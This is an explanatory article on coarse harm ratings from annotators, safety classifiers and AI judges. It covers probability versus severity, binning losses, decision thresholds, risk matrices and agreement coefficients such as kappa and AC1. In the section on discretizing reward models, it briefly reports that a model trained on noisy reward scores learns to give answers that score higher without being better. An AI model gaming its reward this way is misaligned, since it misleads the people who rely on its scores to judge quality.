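# Coarse harm ratings by people and AI models: how reliable and valid they are

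## What a harm rating is and what it is used for

A harm rating is a judgement of how harmful a piece of content is, or how likely it is to be harmful, expressed as a category or a number. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms collect these ratings for users' prompts, AI responses and posts. Some ratings come from people, called annotators. Others come from safety classifiers, which are models trained to label content as harmful (called "guard models" if they are built on a language model), or from AI judges, which are general language models prompted to rate content. Many of these ratings end up as one of a few ordered levels, such as negligible, low, medium and high. Such a short scale is convenient, but it is less clear whether it keeps the information a decision needs, whether raters apply it consistently, or whether it measures harm at all.

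### One response and three ratings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to find out where an ex-partner has moved. The chatbot warns that the ex-partner may not want contact, then suggests property records, tagged photos and mutual friends. (The case and its ratings are invented.) An annotator rates the exchange "medium" on a four-level scale. A safety classifier outputs a score of 0.62, and the software around it labels scores from 0.5 up to 0.8 "medium". A developer asks an AI judge to rate the harm from 1 to 5, and it gives a 3.

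On a dashboard these look like agreement, but they may not be ratings of the same thing.

The annotator probably worked from a written rubric, which can describe severity, meaning how bad the harm is or would be. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides severity rubrics for 11 topics, each with a safe level 0 and four levels above it. Under privacy invasion, a response that only discusses the practice is at level 1, general instructions are at level 2, detailed instructions at level 3 and directly actionable ones at level 4. The paper also shows that responses to the same question can vary widely in severity. Asked how to build a bomb, a model might refuse, lecture on the consequences, outline the process, give a step-by-step guide, or add links to materials and encouragement to that guide. The ex-partner response gives general instructions, so a rating near the middle is a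 reasonable way to apply a rubric like this.

The classifier's 0.62 has another origin. Many guard models answer with one of two words, "safe" or "unsafe", and compute a raw number called a logit, written *z*, for each. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, give a common way to turn the two logits into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

A value of 0.62 means that the logit for "unsafe" is about 0.49 higher than the logit for "safe". The formula doesn't include severity, so the result is a harm probability, which is how likely the item is to be harmful or break the policy. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, even though a reader might well find the second more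 severe.

Binning can hide the difference between probability and severity scores. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a developer instructs a model to be as mean as possible and asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. For harassment, the output has a probability score of about 0.72 and a severity score of about 0.31, but both are rated "medium".

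The AI judge's 3 is the hardest rating to interpret. It could mean moderate severity, or it could be the midpoint that a rater picks when torn between 1 and 5, in which case it mostly reflects low confidence. Annotators can use "medium" in this way too. People easily confuse confidence with harm probability because a two-way classifier's confidence in the likelier label is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the harm probability. The two differ widely when *p* is low. For example, when *p* is 0.02, the confidence is 0.98.

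Vendors' terms do little to clarify what a score means. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide defines a category score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes documentation that also warns that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Google Cloud calls the number behind its probability levels a "confidence score". The toxicity models described in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* score the perceived impact of a comment on a conversation, which could also be read as the share of readers who would find the comment toxic.

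Meta describes the severity of a post as how likely it is to lead to harm, online or offline, so "severity" here is a probability. Meta lists the likelihood that the post violates policy as a separate factor. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. By that definition, a "risk score" should reflect both, but Ding and colleagues use the term for a number intended to reflect severity.

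### Terms

The examples below all continue the ex-partner case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One of a few ordered categories on a harm scale; nobody knows that the distances between them are equal | The annotator's "medium" |
| Score | A fine-grained number for an item, before anyone cuts it into levels | The classifier's 0.62 |
| Binning | Replacing a score by the level whose range it falls in | 0.62 becomes "medium" |
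| Cut point | The score at which one level ends and the next begins | 0.5, between "low" and "medium" |
| Decision threshold | The score above which a particular user should act, given the costs of the two kinds of error | A chatbot for teenagers blocks above 0.3, because a missed stalking guide costs it far more than a needless refusal |
| Reliability | How far repeated ratings of the same items agree, across raters, occasions or prompts | A second annotator also picks "medium" |
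| Validity | How far a rating measures what its makers intend and supports the use they make of it | "Medium" tracks how much the response would help a stalker, and not how rude it sounds |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 responses with a score of 0.62, about 62 break the policy |

A cut point belongs to the scale and a decision threshold belongs to a user. Nothing guarantees that they coincide.

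A rating method can also be reliable, valid or calibrated without being all three. Suppose 5% of responses on a platform break the rules, and a classifier gives every response a 0.05 probability of breaking them. Its scores are perfectly calibrated and perfectly repeatable, but they are not valid, because a stalking guide gets the same score as a recipe. Calibration also applies only to probabilities, so a rating such as "medium" can't be checked for calibration until someone assigns it a number.

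Validity is the most demanding of the three because it depends on the use. The standards of the main American testing and psychology associations define it as support for a particular interpretation of scores for a particular purpose, and Shepard (2016) stresses that this definition treats interpretation and use as one idea, not two steps. On that view, the classifier's 0.62 might be valid for catching policy violations but invalid for deciding which violation is worst.

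In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) add a distinction from the social sciences between disputes about a concept and disputes about the instrument that measures it. Whether "harm" in the ex-partner case includes the fear felt by someone whose ex-partner might turn up, or only an actual assault, is a dispute about the concept, and lawyers, users and victims' groups can join it. Whether annotators follow the resulting rubric is a question about the instrument. A team that never discusses the concept still decides by default what counts as harm when it writes its annotation guidelines.

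### What people do with a rating

The most direct use of a harm rating is to decide whether to block or allow a response. For this, a single platform only needs the rating to show whether the response is above or below its own decision threshold. It doesn't matter whether all the responses above the threshold have the same label.

Users who share one rating may need different cutoffs. Perspective API suggests that developers use a toxicity score to give feedback to commenters, help moderators, or let readers filter what they see, and a reader may want a different cutoff from a moderator. Ding and colleagues describe strict, moderate and loose platforms that act at 20, 40 and 60 on a severity score from 0 to 100. Each platform needs only one cutoff, but whoever supplies the rating has to make all three available.

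A review queue needs an ordering. If 10,000 posts await review, 3,000 of them are labeled "high" and staff can read only 500 today, the label is not enough to decide which 500 to read. Meta orders its queue by severity, how fast people are sharing the content, and the likelihood of a violation. One pipeline can use both a cutoff and an ordering. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described a system that could remove content automatically when a violation was nearly certain, and ranked less certain cases for people to review.

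Ratings also serve as labels for training data. Meta, for example, feeds its reviewers' decisions back into its technology in this way. How detailed the labels must be depends on the model being trained. A safe/unsafe classifier needs only two labels. Yin and colleagues train a model to predict five levels, so their labels must distinguish all five. Ding and colleagues train theirs towards a target score, with a reward that falls in proportion to the distance between the model's score and the target. This treats a miss of 20 points as twice as bad as a miss of 10 for the same item, so the distances between scores must be meaningful, as well as their order. A model trained on ratings also learns their errors.

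Finally, developers use harm ratings to compare models. They can calculate the share of each model's responses rated at or above some level, which requires a single cutoff. They can also average the harm over all of a model's responses, but then they need to know how far apart the levels are as well as their order.

### Types of scale and the trouble with averages

The reason goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Measurement, for Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and the rules determine which arithmetic makes sense afterwards. On a nominal scale the numerals are only names: privacy could be category 1 and weapons category 2, or the other way round. On an ordinal scale the order counts, and any relabelling that preserves it is equally good. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, and harm levels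 belong here too. An interval scale also has equal steps, like Celsius, so the only permissible changes are to stretch the scale or shift its starting point. (Calling one response "twice as harmful" as another takes still more, a ratio scale with a true zero.)

Suppose two chatbots each answer ten dangerous questions. All ten of chatbot A's responses are rated "medium", while six of chatbot B's are rated "low" and four "high". If low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3, A averages 2.0 and B averages 1.8, so B looks safer. If high = 10 instead, the levels stay in the same order and A still averages 2.0, but B averages 4.6, so A looks safer even though no response has changed.

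B has the lower average only if the step from low to medium is more than 40% of the distance from low to high. The codes 1, 2 and 3 make it 50%. Anyone who averages them is therefore assuming, usually without noticing, that "high" is as much worse than "medium" as "medium" is than "low".

The median avoids the assumption, because B's median response is "low" and A's is "medium" under any numbering that keeps the order. But it doesn't reflect B's four "high" responses, which may be what a safety team worries about. For reasons like this, statisticians have long criticized using Stevens's types as rules for choosing statistics. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the right statistic depends on the question and on the consequences of being wrong, and that averages of ordinal data have often proved useful. Stevens conceded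 that such averages can be useful, and his narrower point that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal still holds.

Using scores does not always avoid the problem. Calibrated harm probabilities avoid it because the average of ten of them is the expected share of violations among the ten. A severity score from 0 to 100 may not. Ding and colleagues, for example, chose to give each of the five severity levels in their rubric a band 20 points wide, but the equal widths don't show that the levels are equally far apart in harm.

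### The case for coarse levels and the case against

Coarse levels are quick to assign, because an annotator chooses among, say, four descriptions instead of deciding between 62 and 67. Policy is also easier to write for levels. A moderator can apply a rule such as "a person reviews every response with detailed instructions", and a lawyer can dispute it, but nobody can describe in words how a 62 differs from a 63. Levels also avoid false precision, since a score with two decimal places suggests a finer judgement than the rater may be able to make. They are still finer than a safe/unsafe label, and Yin and colleagues defend them on that ground. Platforms with different tolerances can each choose the level at which they act, and a written rubric shows the guidelines that a safe/unsafe label hides.

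The argument against levels is that binning discards differences within a level and exaggerates differences at its edges. With cut points at 0.5 and 0.8, a response at 0.51 gets the same label as one at 0.79 and a different label from one at 0.49. The 0.5 cut point may have been chosen because it is a round number. Platforms also differ in strictness and change their minds, as Ding and colleagues point out, and a score lets them move the threshold without rating everything again. Scores can be converted to levels later, but not the reverse. Defenders of levels can reply that binning discards mostly noise. If slightly rewording the ex-partner response could move its score anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, labeling it "medium" loses very little information. But if the score would stay within a few hundredths of 0.62, and responses at 0.62 really do break the policy less often than responses at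 0.75, the label omits information that a platform with its threshold at 0.65 needs.

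## What a decision loses when a harm score is cut into levels

How much that omission matters to the platform depends on how bad it is to block a harmless response and how bad it is to allow a harmful one. We assume for now that the score is calibrated. The ex-partner response has a harm probability of 0.62, so there is a 38% chance that blocking it is a mistake and a 62% chance that allowing it is.

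### The decision threshold

Let C_false be the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a response with harm probability *p*, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

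The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is a special case of the general rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost.

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false block. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. So platforms that consider misses much worse than false blocks have thresholds near the bottom of the range, where a coarse scale may have only one level.

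The threshold for human review is calculated slightly differently, because a review costs the same whether or not the post is harmful. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use a cost model of this kind, in which the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the cost of a miss. If a review costs $1 and a miss costs $10, a review is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.1.

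All this compares the threshold with the real frequency of harm among responses with a given score. Decision-makers don't know that frequency in practice, so they use the score instead, as *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) notes. If only 10% of the responses that a classifier scores at 0.3 are harmful, a user with a threshold of 0.1 should act at a score of 0.3. Miscalibration therefore moves the right cut point, but the reasoning below still works as long as harm is more frequent at higher scores.

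### When binning costs nothing

For a user with a threshold of 0.1, two levels with a cut point at 0.1 are as good as the full score. If a second user has a threshold of 0.5, three levels are enough for both: below 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.5, and above 0.5.

K thresholds divide the range of scores into K + 1 intervals. Each user wants to treat all the responses within an interval alike, so K + 1 levels lose nothing that any of these users needs. A platform that allows some posts, reviews others and blocks the rest contributes two thresholds to K. The strict, moderate and loose platforms that Ding and colleagues describe would need four levels.

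*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves a related result for a forecaster who advises one decision-maker. The forecaster can restrict its predictions to a finite set, built from the thresholds at which the decision-maker's best action changes, and still get the same expected benefit. The calibration error that matters for the decision rises by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

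But whoever sets the cut points has to know the thresholds. A platform that bins scores for its own use can know them, but a vendor with thousands of customers probably can't, especially as those customers' costs change.

### Two users and four ways to report a score

Suppose scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A cautious user assigns a loss of 9 to a miss and 1 to a false block, so the threshold is 0.1. A second user assigns a loss of 1 to each mistake, so the threshold is 0.5. The table gives the lowest expected loss per response that each user can achieve.

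| What the user sees | Cautious user (threshold 0.1) | Equal-cost user (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The full score | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Four equal levels | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two levels, cut at 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Three levels, cut at 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

With the full score, the cautious user allows the 10% of responses that score below 0.1. Their average harm probability is 0.05, so they contribute 0.1 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.045 to the loss. The user blocks the other 90%, of which 45% are harmless. These contribute 0.9 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.405, which brings the total loss to 0.45.

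With four equal levels, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.25 and has an average harm probability of 0.125, which is above the cautious user's threshold. This user therefore does best by blocking every response, which they could do just as well without a rating. Half of all responses are harmless, so the loss is 0.50. Allowing the lowest level would raise the loss to about 0.56.

The user who weighs both kinds of error equally loses nothing with four levels, because one of the cut points is at 0.5. With two levels, all responses above 0.1 get the same label. Their average harm probability is 0.55, so this user blocks them all, including many that are probably harmless, and the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.41.

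A two-level scale is thus better than a four-level one for the first user but worse for the second, and the position of the cut points matters more than their number.

There is a simple formula behind these numbers. Treating a response the wrong way costs (C_false + C_miss) times the distance between its harm probability and the threshold. When scores are evenly spread, the extra loss from binning is

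½ × (C_false + C_miss) × d²

where *d* is the distance from the user's threshold to the nearest edge of the level that contains it. For the cautious user with four levels, this is ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, and for the equal-cost user with two levels it is ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 0.16. Because the distance is squared, small misplacements are cheap. Moving the cautious user's cut point from 0.1 to 0.12 would add only 0.002.

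Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a benchmark that reports it would not show the cautious user's loss. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for two-way classifiers at two of the three.

### Why binning can't add information

Anyone who has the score can work out the level, and so can copy any policy based on levels. The statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a general theory, starting with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An "experiment" in this theory is any source of signals about an unknown fact, such as whether a response is harmful. A second experiment is a garbling of a first if someone could produce its signals from the first's signals alone, by merging values or adding noise. The central theorem is that the first experiment is at least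 as good as the second for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

Binning merges values, so the levels are a garbling of the score and can't lead to better decisions for anyone who makes the best use of both. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the theory of such comparisons to signals with infinitely many values, which include continuous scores. When there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless, the comparison depends only on how often each signal leads to the two kinds of error, which are flagging harmless items and missing harmful ones.

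Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked in this way. Nobody can reconstruct the two-level scale in the table from the four equal levels, or the reverse, which is why each is better for one of the users. A scale with more levels is certain to be at least as good only if its levels subdivide the old ones. Eight equal levels subdivide the four, but seven don't. The equal-cost user would do slightly worse with seven than with four because none of the six cut points is at 0.5.

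Some evidence seems to point the other way. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models, which score responses during the training of a language model, often give different scores to equally good answers. For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who both won titles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't. A language model trained on such scores learns to give answers that score higher without being better.

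To address this, they run the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off, measure how much its scores vary, and group responses whose scores are too close to tell apart. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the raw scores and was often much better.

This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which is about users who make the best possible use of a signal. The training process falls short of that because it treats every difference in score as real. The grouping also uses the variation between runs, which a single score doesn't include. The result supports the argument that levels filter out noise, at least where the user of a score would otherwise overreact to it. But the groups are based on measured noise, and cut points at round numbers would have no such justification. The experiments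 were also about the quality of answers, so it is a guess that harm scores would behave similarly.

### The average loss over many users

When nobody knows the users' thresholds, one option is to average over all of them. The Brier score does this in effect. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. If the true harm probability is *p* and the rating states *m*, the expected squared error is

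p(1 − p) + (p − m)²

The first term is uncertainty that no rating can remove. The second is the penalty for stating *m* when the truth is *p*.

Suppose again that scores are calibrated and evenly spread. The first term then averages 1/6. Now round each score to the midpoint of one of *k* equal levels. The rounding error is spread evenly between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k), and the average of its square is 1/(12k²). Compared with the unrounded Brier score of 1/6, this is an increase of 1/(2k²):

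| Number of equal levels | Increase in the Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1.0% |

These percentages apply to decisions too. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each user's costs add up to 1. Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score is then exactly twice the users' average loss. (The main statement of their theorem omits the factor of two, but the proof includes it.) Four equal levels therefore raise the average loss by 3.1%. That average includes users like the equal-cost user, whose loss does not change, and the cautious one, whose loss rises by 11%.

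Real thresholds, however, aren't spread evenly from 0 to 1. Medical statisticians have raised the same objection to the Brier score, since no doctor would wait for a 90% chance of cancer before ordering a biopsy. Flores and colleagues respond with a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

The restriction matters a lot for harm ratings. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.20, and scores are still uniform, four levels of equal width raise the average loss by 7.6%. Moving the four levels' cut points to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 reduces the increase to 0.6%. It would take 11 levels of equal width to do as well.

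Model developers face a similar choice about where to be precise. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) considers a developer who has several plausible guesses about users' thresholds but cannot say how likely each one is. The paper shows how to divide a fixed amount of extra training emphasis among the thresholds to make the worst case as good as possible, while keeping a minimum of emphasis everywhere. A vendor choosing cut points could likewise put most of them where thresholds are likely, without leaving the rest of the range as a single level.

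### What changes when most scores are low

The table is based on evenly spread scores. Most content on most platforms is harmless, so calibrated scores will bunch near 0, and the rounding loss can then be much larger or much smaller than the table's figures.

Suppose all scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. With four equal levels, every response falls in the lowest one. If users read that level as its midpoint, 0.125, they overestimate the harm probability of every response, and the Brier score rises by about 14%. If they read it as the average score of its responses, 0.05, the Brier score rises by only 1.8%.

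The Brier score rises by only 1.8%, even though every response now gets the same rating and the rating carries no information. Suppose a user assigns a loss of 19 to a miss and 1 to a false block, and so blocks responses whose probability of harm is above 0.05. This user's expected loss per response is 0.70 with the full score and 0.95 with the single level, which is 36% higher. A user who weighs the two errors equally would allow every response in either case, so binning adds nothing to their loss. When harm is rare, a small rise in the Brier score is therefore weak evidence that binning is safe, because most of the Brier score comes from uncertainty that neither the full score nor the level could remove.

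Information theory gives another view of the same problem. The information in a rating, measured in bits, is at most

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of items at level *i*. Four levels carry at most 2 bits, and they reach that limit only if raters use all four equally often. If they use them 97%, 2%, 0.7% and 0.3% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.23 bits. Even that is a ceiling on what the rating could convey about harm, since it assumes that no rating is a mistake.

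A more detailed scale helps only if it divides the part where most items fall. Splitting "high" into "high" and "extreme" would affect only 0.3% of items. Splitting the lowest level could add much more information, if the scores within it reflect real differences.

### Ordering a review queue

With those shares, a queue of 10,000 posts has 9,700 at the lowest level, 200 at the next, 70 at the third and 30 at the top. Two posts picked at random have the same level 94% of the time. If moderators can read 500 posts, they read all 300 above the lowest level and must choose 200 of the remaining 9,700 at random. If they can read only 50, they read the top 30 and choose 20 of the next 70 at random.

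Ties can make moderators miss harmful posts even when raters use all the levels equally. Suppose 10,000 posts have calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and there are enough staff to read 500. Reading the 500 posts with the highest scores would find about 488 harmful ones, because their average harm probability is 0.975. If the scores are cut into four equal levels, the moderators have to choose 500 at random from the 2,500 posts in the top level, where the average is 0.875, and would find about 438, or 50 fewer.

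If the staff could read exactly 2,500 posts, the two methods would find the same number. So a queue also has something like a decision threshold, but fixed cut points will rarely match it, because it can change from day to day with how many posts arrive and how many moderators are at work.

The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Flores and colleagues recommend it when the number of items that staff can handle varies. In this example, cutting the score into levels lowers the AUC only from 0.833 to 0.813 if ties are broken at random. But the AUC averages over the whole queue, and moderators who read 5% of it care about the top. A sensible compromise for them is to show people the level but sort the queue by the score.

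### Tables that combine likelihood and severity

Missing a usable bomb guide is much worse than missing an insult, though the analysis so far has treated all misses as equally bad. The decision threshold should therefore fall as severity rises. It is 0.2 when a miss is 4 times as bad as a false block, and 0.01 when a miss is 99 times as bad.

Many organizations set priorities with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood levels on one side and severity levels on the other. Each cell contains a priority such as low, medium or high, which is usually meant to represent likelihood multiplied by severity. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found several problems.

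One problem is poor resolution. Cox found that typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The reason can be seen in the simplest case, a table with two levels on each side, both cut at 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1. The high-high cell contains products of the two values from 0.25 to 1 and the low-low cell contains products from 0 to 0.25, so they don't overlap. The two mixed cells contain products from 0 to 0.5 and overlap with both. The table can therefore safely compare two hazards only when one is in the high-high cell and the other is in the low-low cell. If all combinations of values are equally common, this is true of 12.5% of pairs.

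The top level can also hide large differences. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, JPT's summary of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil industry, describes a table whose worst level starts at a loss of $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP, would be at the same level.

Tables can also rank hazards in the wrong order, which is a worse problem. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both plausibly get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills are rated negligible in severity and get medium priority, while the weekly spill gets high priority. The small spills total 52.5 pounds a week, more than five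 times as much as the other leak.

Reversals like this are hard to avoid because cells have horizontal and vertical edges, while combinations of likelihood and severity with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve. The curve has to cut across cells, so some points in a higher-priority cell have a smaller product than some points in a lower-priority one.

Reversals become the rule when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. In the two-by-two table, let low-low be low priority, high-high be high priority and the mixed cells be medium. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, in which likelihood and severity always add up to a constant. With a constant of 0.75, the table might contain these invented kinds of content:

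| Kind of content | Harm probability | Severity | Product | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline insults | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Veiled threats | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| Vague weapons advice | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The veiled threats have more than twice the expected harm of the other two but the lowest priority. Every low item on this line has more expected harm than every medium item, because the product is above 0.125 for low items and below it for medium ones. A team that uses the table to choose between a low item and a medium one will be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls tables "worse than useless" in such cases.

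We don't know how common this pattern is in harm ratings, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many fields because organizations work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. On a platform, for example, mild abuse may be common and easy to recognize, while the most dangerous requests may be rare and ambiguous.

Cox also worked out which tables avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions:

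- Every hazard at the top priority has a larger product than every hazard at the bottom priority.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity can't move a hazard straight from the bottom priority to the top.
- Hazards with equal products get equal priorities, as far as the cells allow, at the top and bottom priorities.

A three-by-three table with three priorities can satisfy these conditions in only one way. The row for the lowest likelihood and the column for the lowest severity must be low priority throughout, only the cell with the highest likelihood and severity can be high priority, and the rest must be medium. When such a table is used for harm ratings, a potentially catastrophic response at the lowest likelihood level has to get the lowest priority, because that level includes likelihoods close to zero. A safety team would probably want to separate a 20% chance of catastrophe from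 a 0.001% chance, but a table with three equal likelihood levels puts both in the lowest level.

Multiplying the level numbers runs into the same trouble as averaging them. Suppose likelihood and severity each have five levels, numbered from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. A hazard at likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and one at likelihood 3 and severity 2 scores 6, so the second looks worse. If 1 is the worst instead, the first hazard scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second scores 3 × 4 = 12. Lower scores are now worse, so the first hazard takes priority. Thomas and colleagues found both conventions in use, with 5 of the 30 papers they reviewed numbering the levels downward.

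### The case for keeping such tables

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept Cox's mathematics but dispute how much it matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on data about 12 blood-borne infections in Canada, which had the negative correlation that Cox warned about (−0.81). The low-priority cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which supports the complaint about poor resolution. But the matrix never gave a real infection a higher priority than one with a greater risk. To produce such a reversal, the researchers had to invent infections that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, got medium priority, while a real virus with an observed risk of 3 got low priority.

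They conclude that organizations should keep using the tables to prompt discussion, but not to make the decision. That seems reasonable for a committee discussing a dozen hazards, but it is less reassuring for automated moderation, where software may apply the table to millions of posts and nobody discusses the results. Twelve infections are also too few to show that reversals are rare, especially since the researchers assigned the severities by judgment.

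*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested another defense of tables, that they communicate risk well. In two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in total, tables were not always better than a short text. People understood the tables better when the labels reflected the real size of the steps, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 for likelihoods that rise fivefold each time. The experiments measured understanding of the tables, and Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that tables improve decisions.

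Other researchers have tried to repair the tables. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), who work on weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, consider a table in which a 10% chance of a moderate event triggers a yellow warning. A forecast with a 9% chance each of a moderate, a severe and an extreme event triggers no warning, because no single chance reaches 10%. One with an 11% chance of a moderate event and no chance of anything worse does trigger it, although that forecast is clearly less threatening.

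They solve this by nesting the severity levels. The forecaster gives the probability that an event will be at least moderate, at least severe, and extreme, and the highest resulting warning applies. The first forecast then has a 27% chance of an event that is at least moderate, and triggers a warning too. A safety classifier could do the same by estimating the probability that a response gives at least general instructions, at least detailed ones, and so on. Nesting prevents a warning from getting weaker as the danger grows, but it still treats an 11% chance and a 39% chance alike because both fall in the same likelihood level.

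When numerical estimates exist, a simpler fix is to multiply them and then divide the product into levels. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a similar scheme for drinking water in Alberta, in which numerical scores for frequency and consequence determine where each risk goes in the table. In the example above, a single cut point at 0.1 on the product would put the veiled threats in a higher level than both the insults and the weapons advice. However, the method needs severity scores on a ratio scale.

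## What the agreement coefficients measure

The calculations so far took each rating as given, but a second annotator may put the same response at a different level. Careful cut points help little if the level depends on who rated the item. To find out how often raters disagree, teams have two or more of them rate the same items and summarize the result in an agreement coefficient. Several coefficients are in common use, and the same ratings can look excellent on one and poor on another.

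### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement, P_o, is the share of items on which two raters choose the same level. It includes agreement that would occur by chance, so if two raters each call 90% of items harmless and the rest harmful without reading them, they still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement expected if each rater used each level as often as they actually did, but independently of the other. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares of ratings at each level and adding up the products. Kappa is therefore the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for unrelated ratings and negative for agreement below chance.

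The correction can be large. On a two-level scale, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 if both raters use the levels equally often. If both use one level for 90% of items, 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11, as Vach and Gerke (2023) show in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. In that case 80% is the lowest agreement possible, and it occurs when the two raters never assign the rarer level to the same item.

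### When severe harm is rare

Suppose two raters each label 1,000 responses "severe" or "not severe". Each calls 20 severe, and they have 10 of those in common.

| | Rater B: severe | Rater B: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: severe | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: not severe | 10 | 970 |

The two raters agree on 980 of the 1,000 items, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. If both raters had used the two levels equally often, 98% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96.

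When one level dominates, kappa can be low even though the raters almost always agree. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. For example, if one rater calls 100 responses harmless and the other calls 99 of them harmless, agreement is 99% and kappa is exactly 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media commentary to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 wherever one of its annotators used only the dominant label, though raw agreement stayed high.

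Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed another coefficient, AC1, to avoid such results. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With *K* levels, and π_k as the average share of ratings at level *k*, the term is

P_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (K − 1)

For two levels, AC1's chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "severe" ratings. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about most items and rate the rest at random, so only the random ratings can produce agreement by chance. Nobody can observe which ratings are random, so Gwet takes a heavily skewed set of ratings as a sign that few of them are. In the example, the chance term is 0.039, and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.039) / (1 − 0.039) = 0.98.

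Vach and Gerke object that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree*. AC1 thus compares the observed agreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it rises as the levels become more skewed. If the two raters had picked their 20 severe responses at random, they would share 0.4 of a response on average, and AC1 would be 0.96. It would still be 0.96 if they had shared none, and it would be 1 if they had shared all 20, so how well the raters agree on which responses are severe can change AC1 by only about 0.04.

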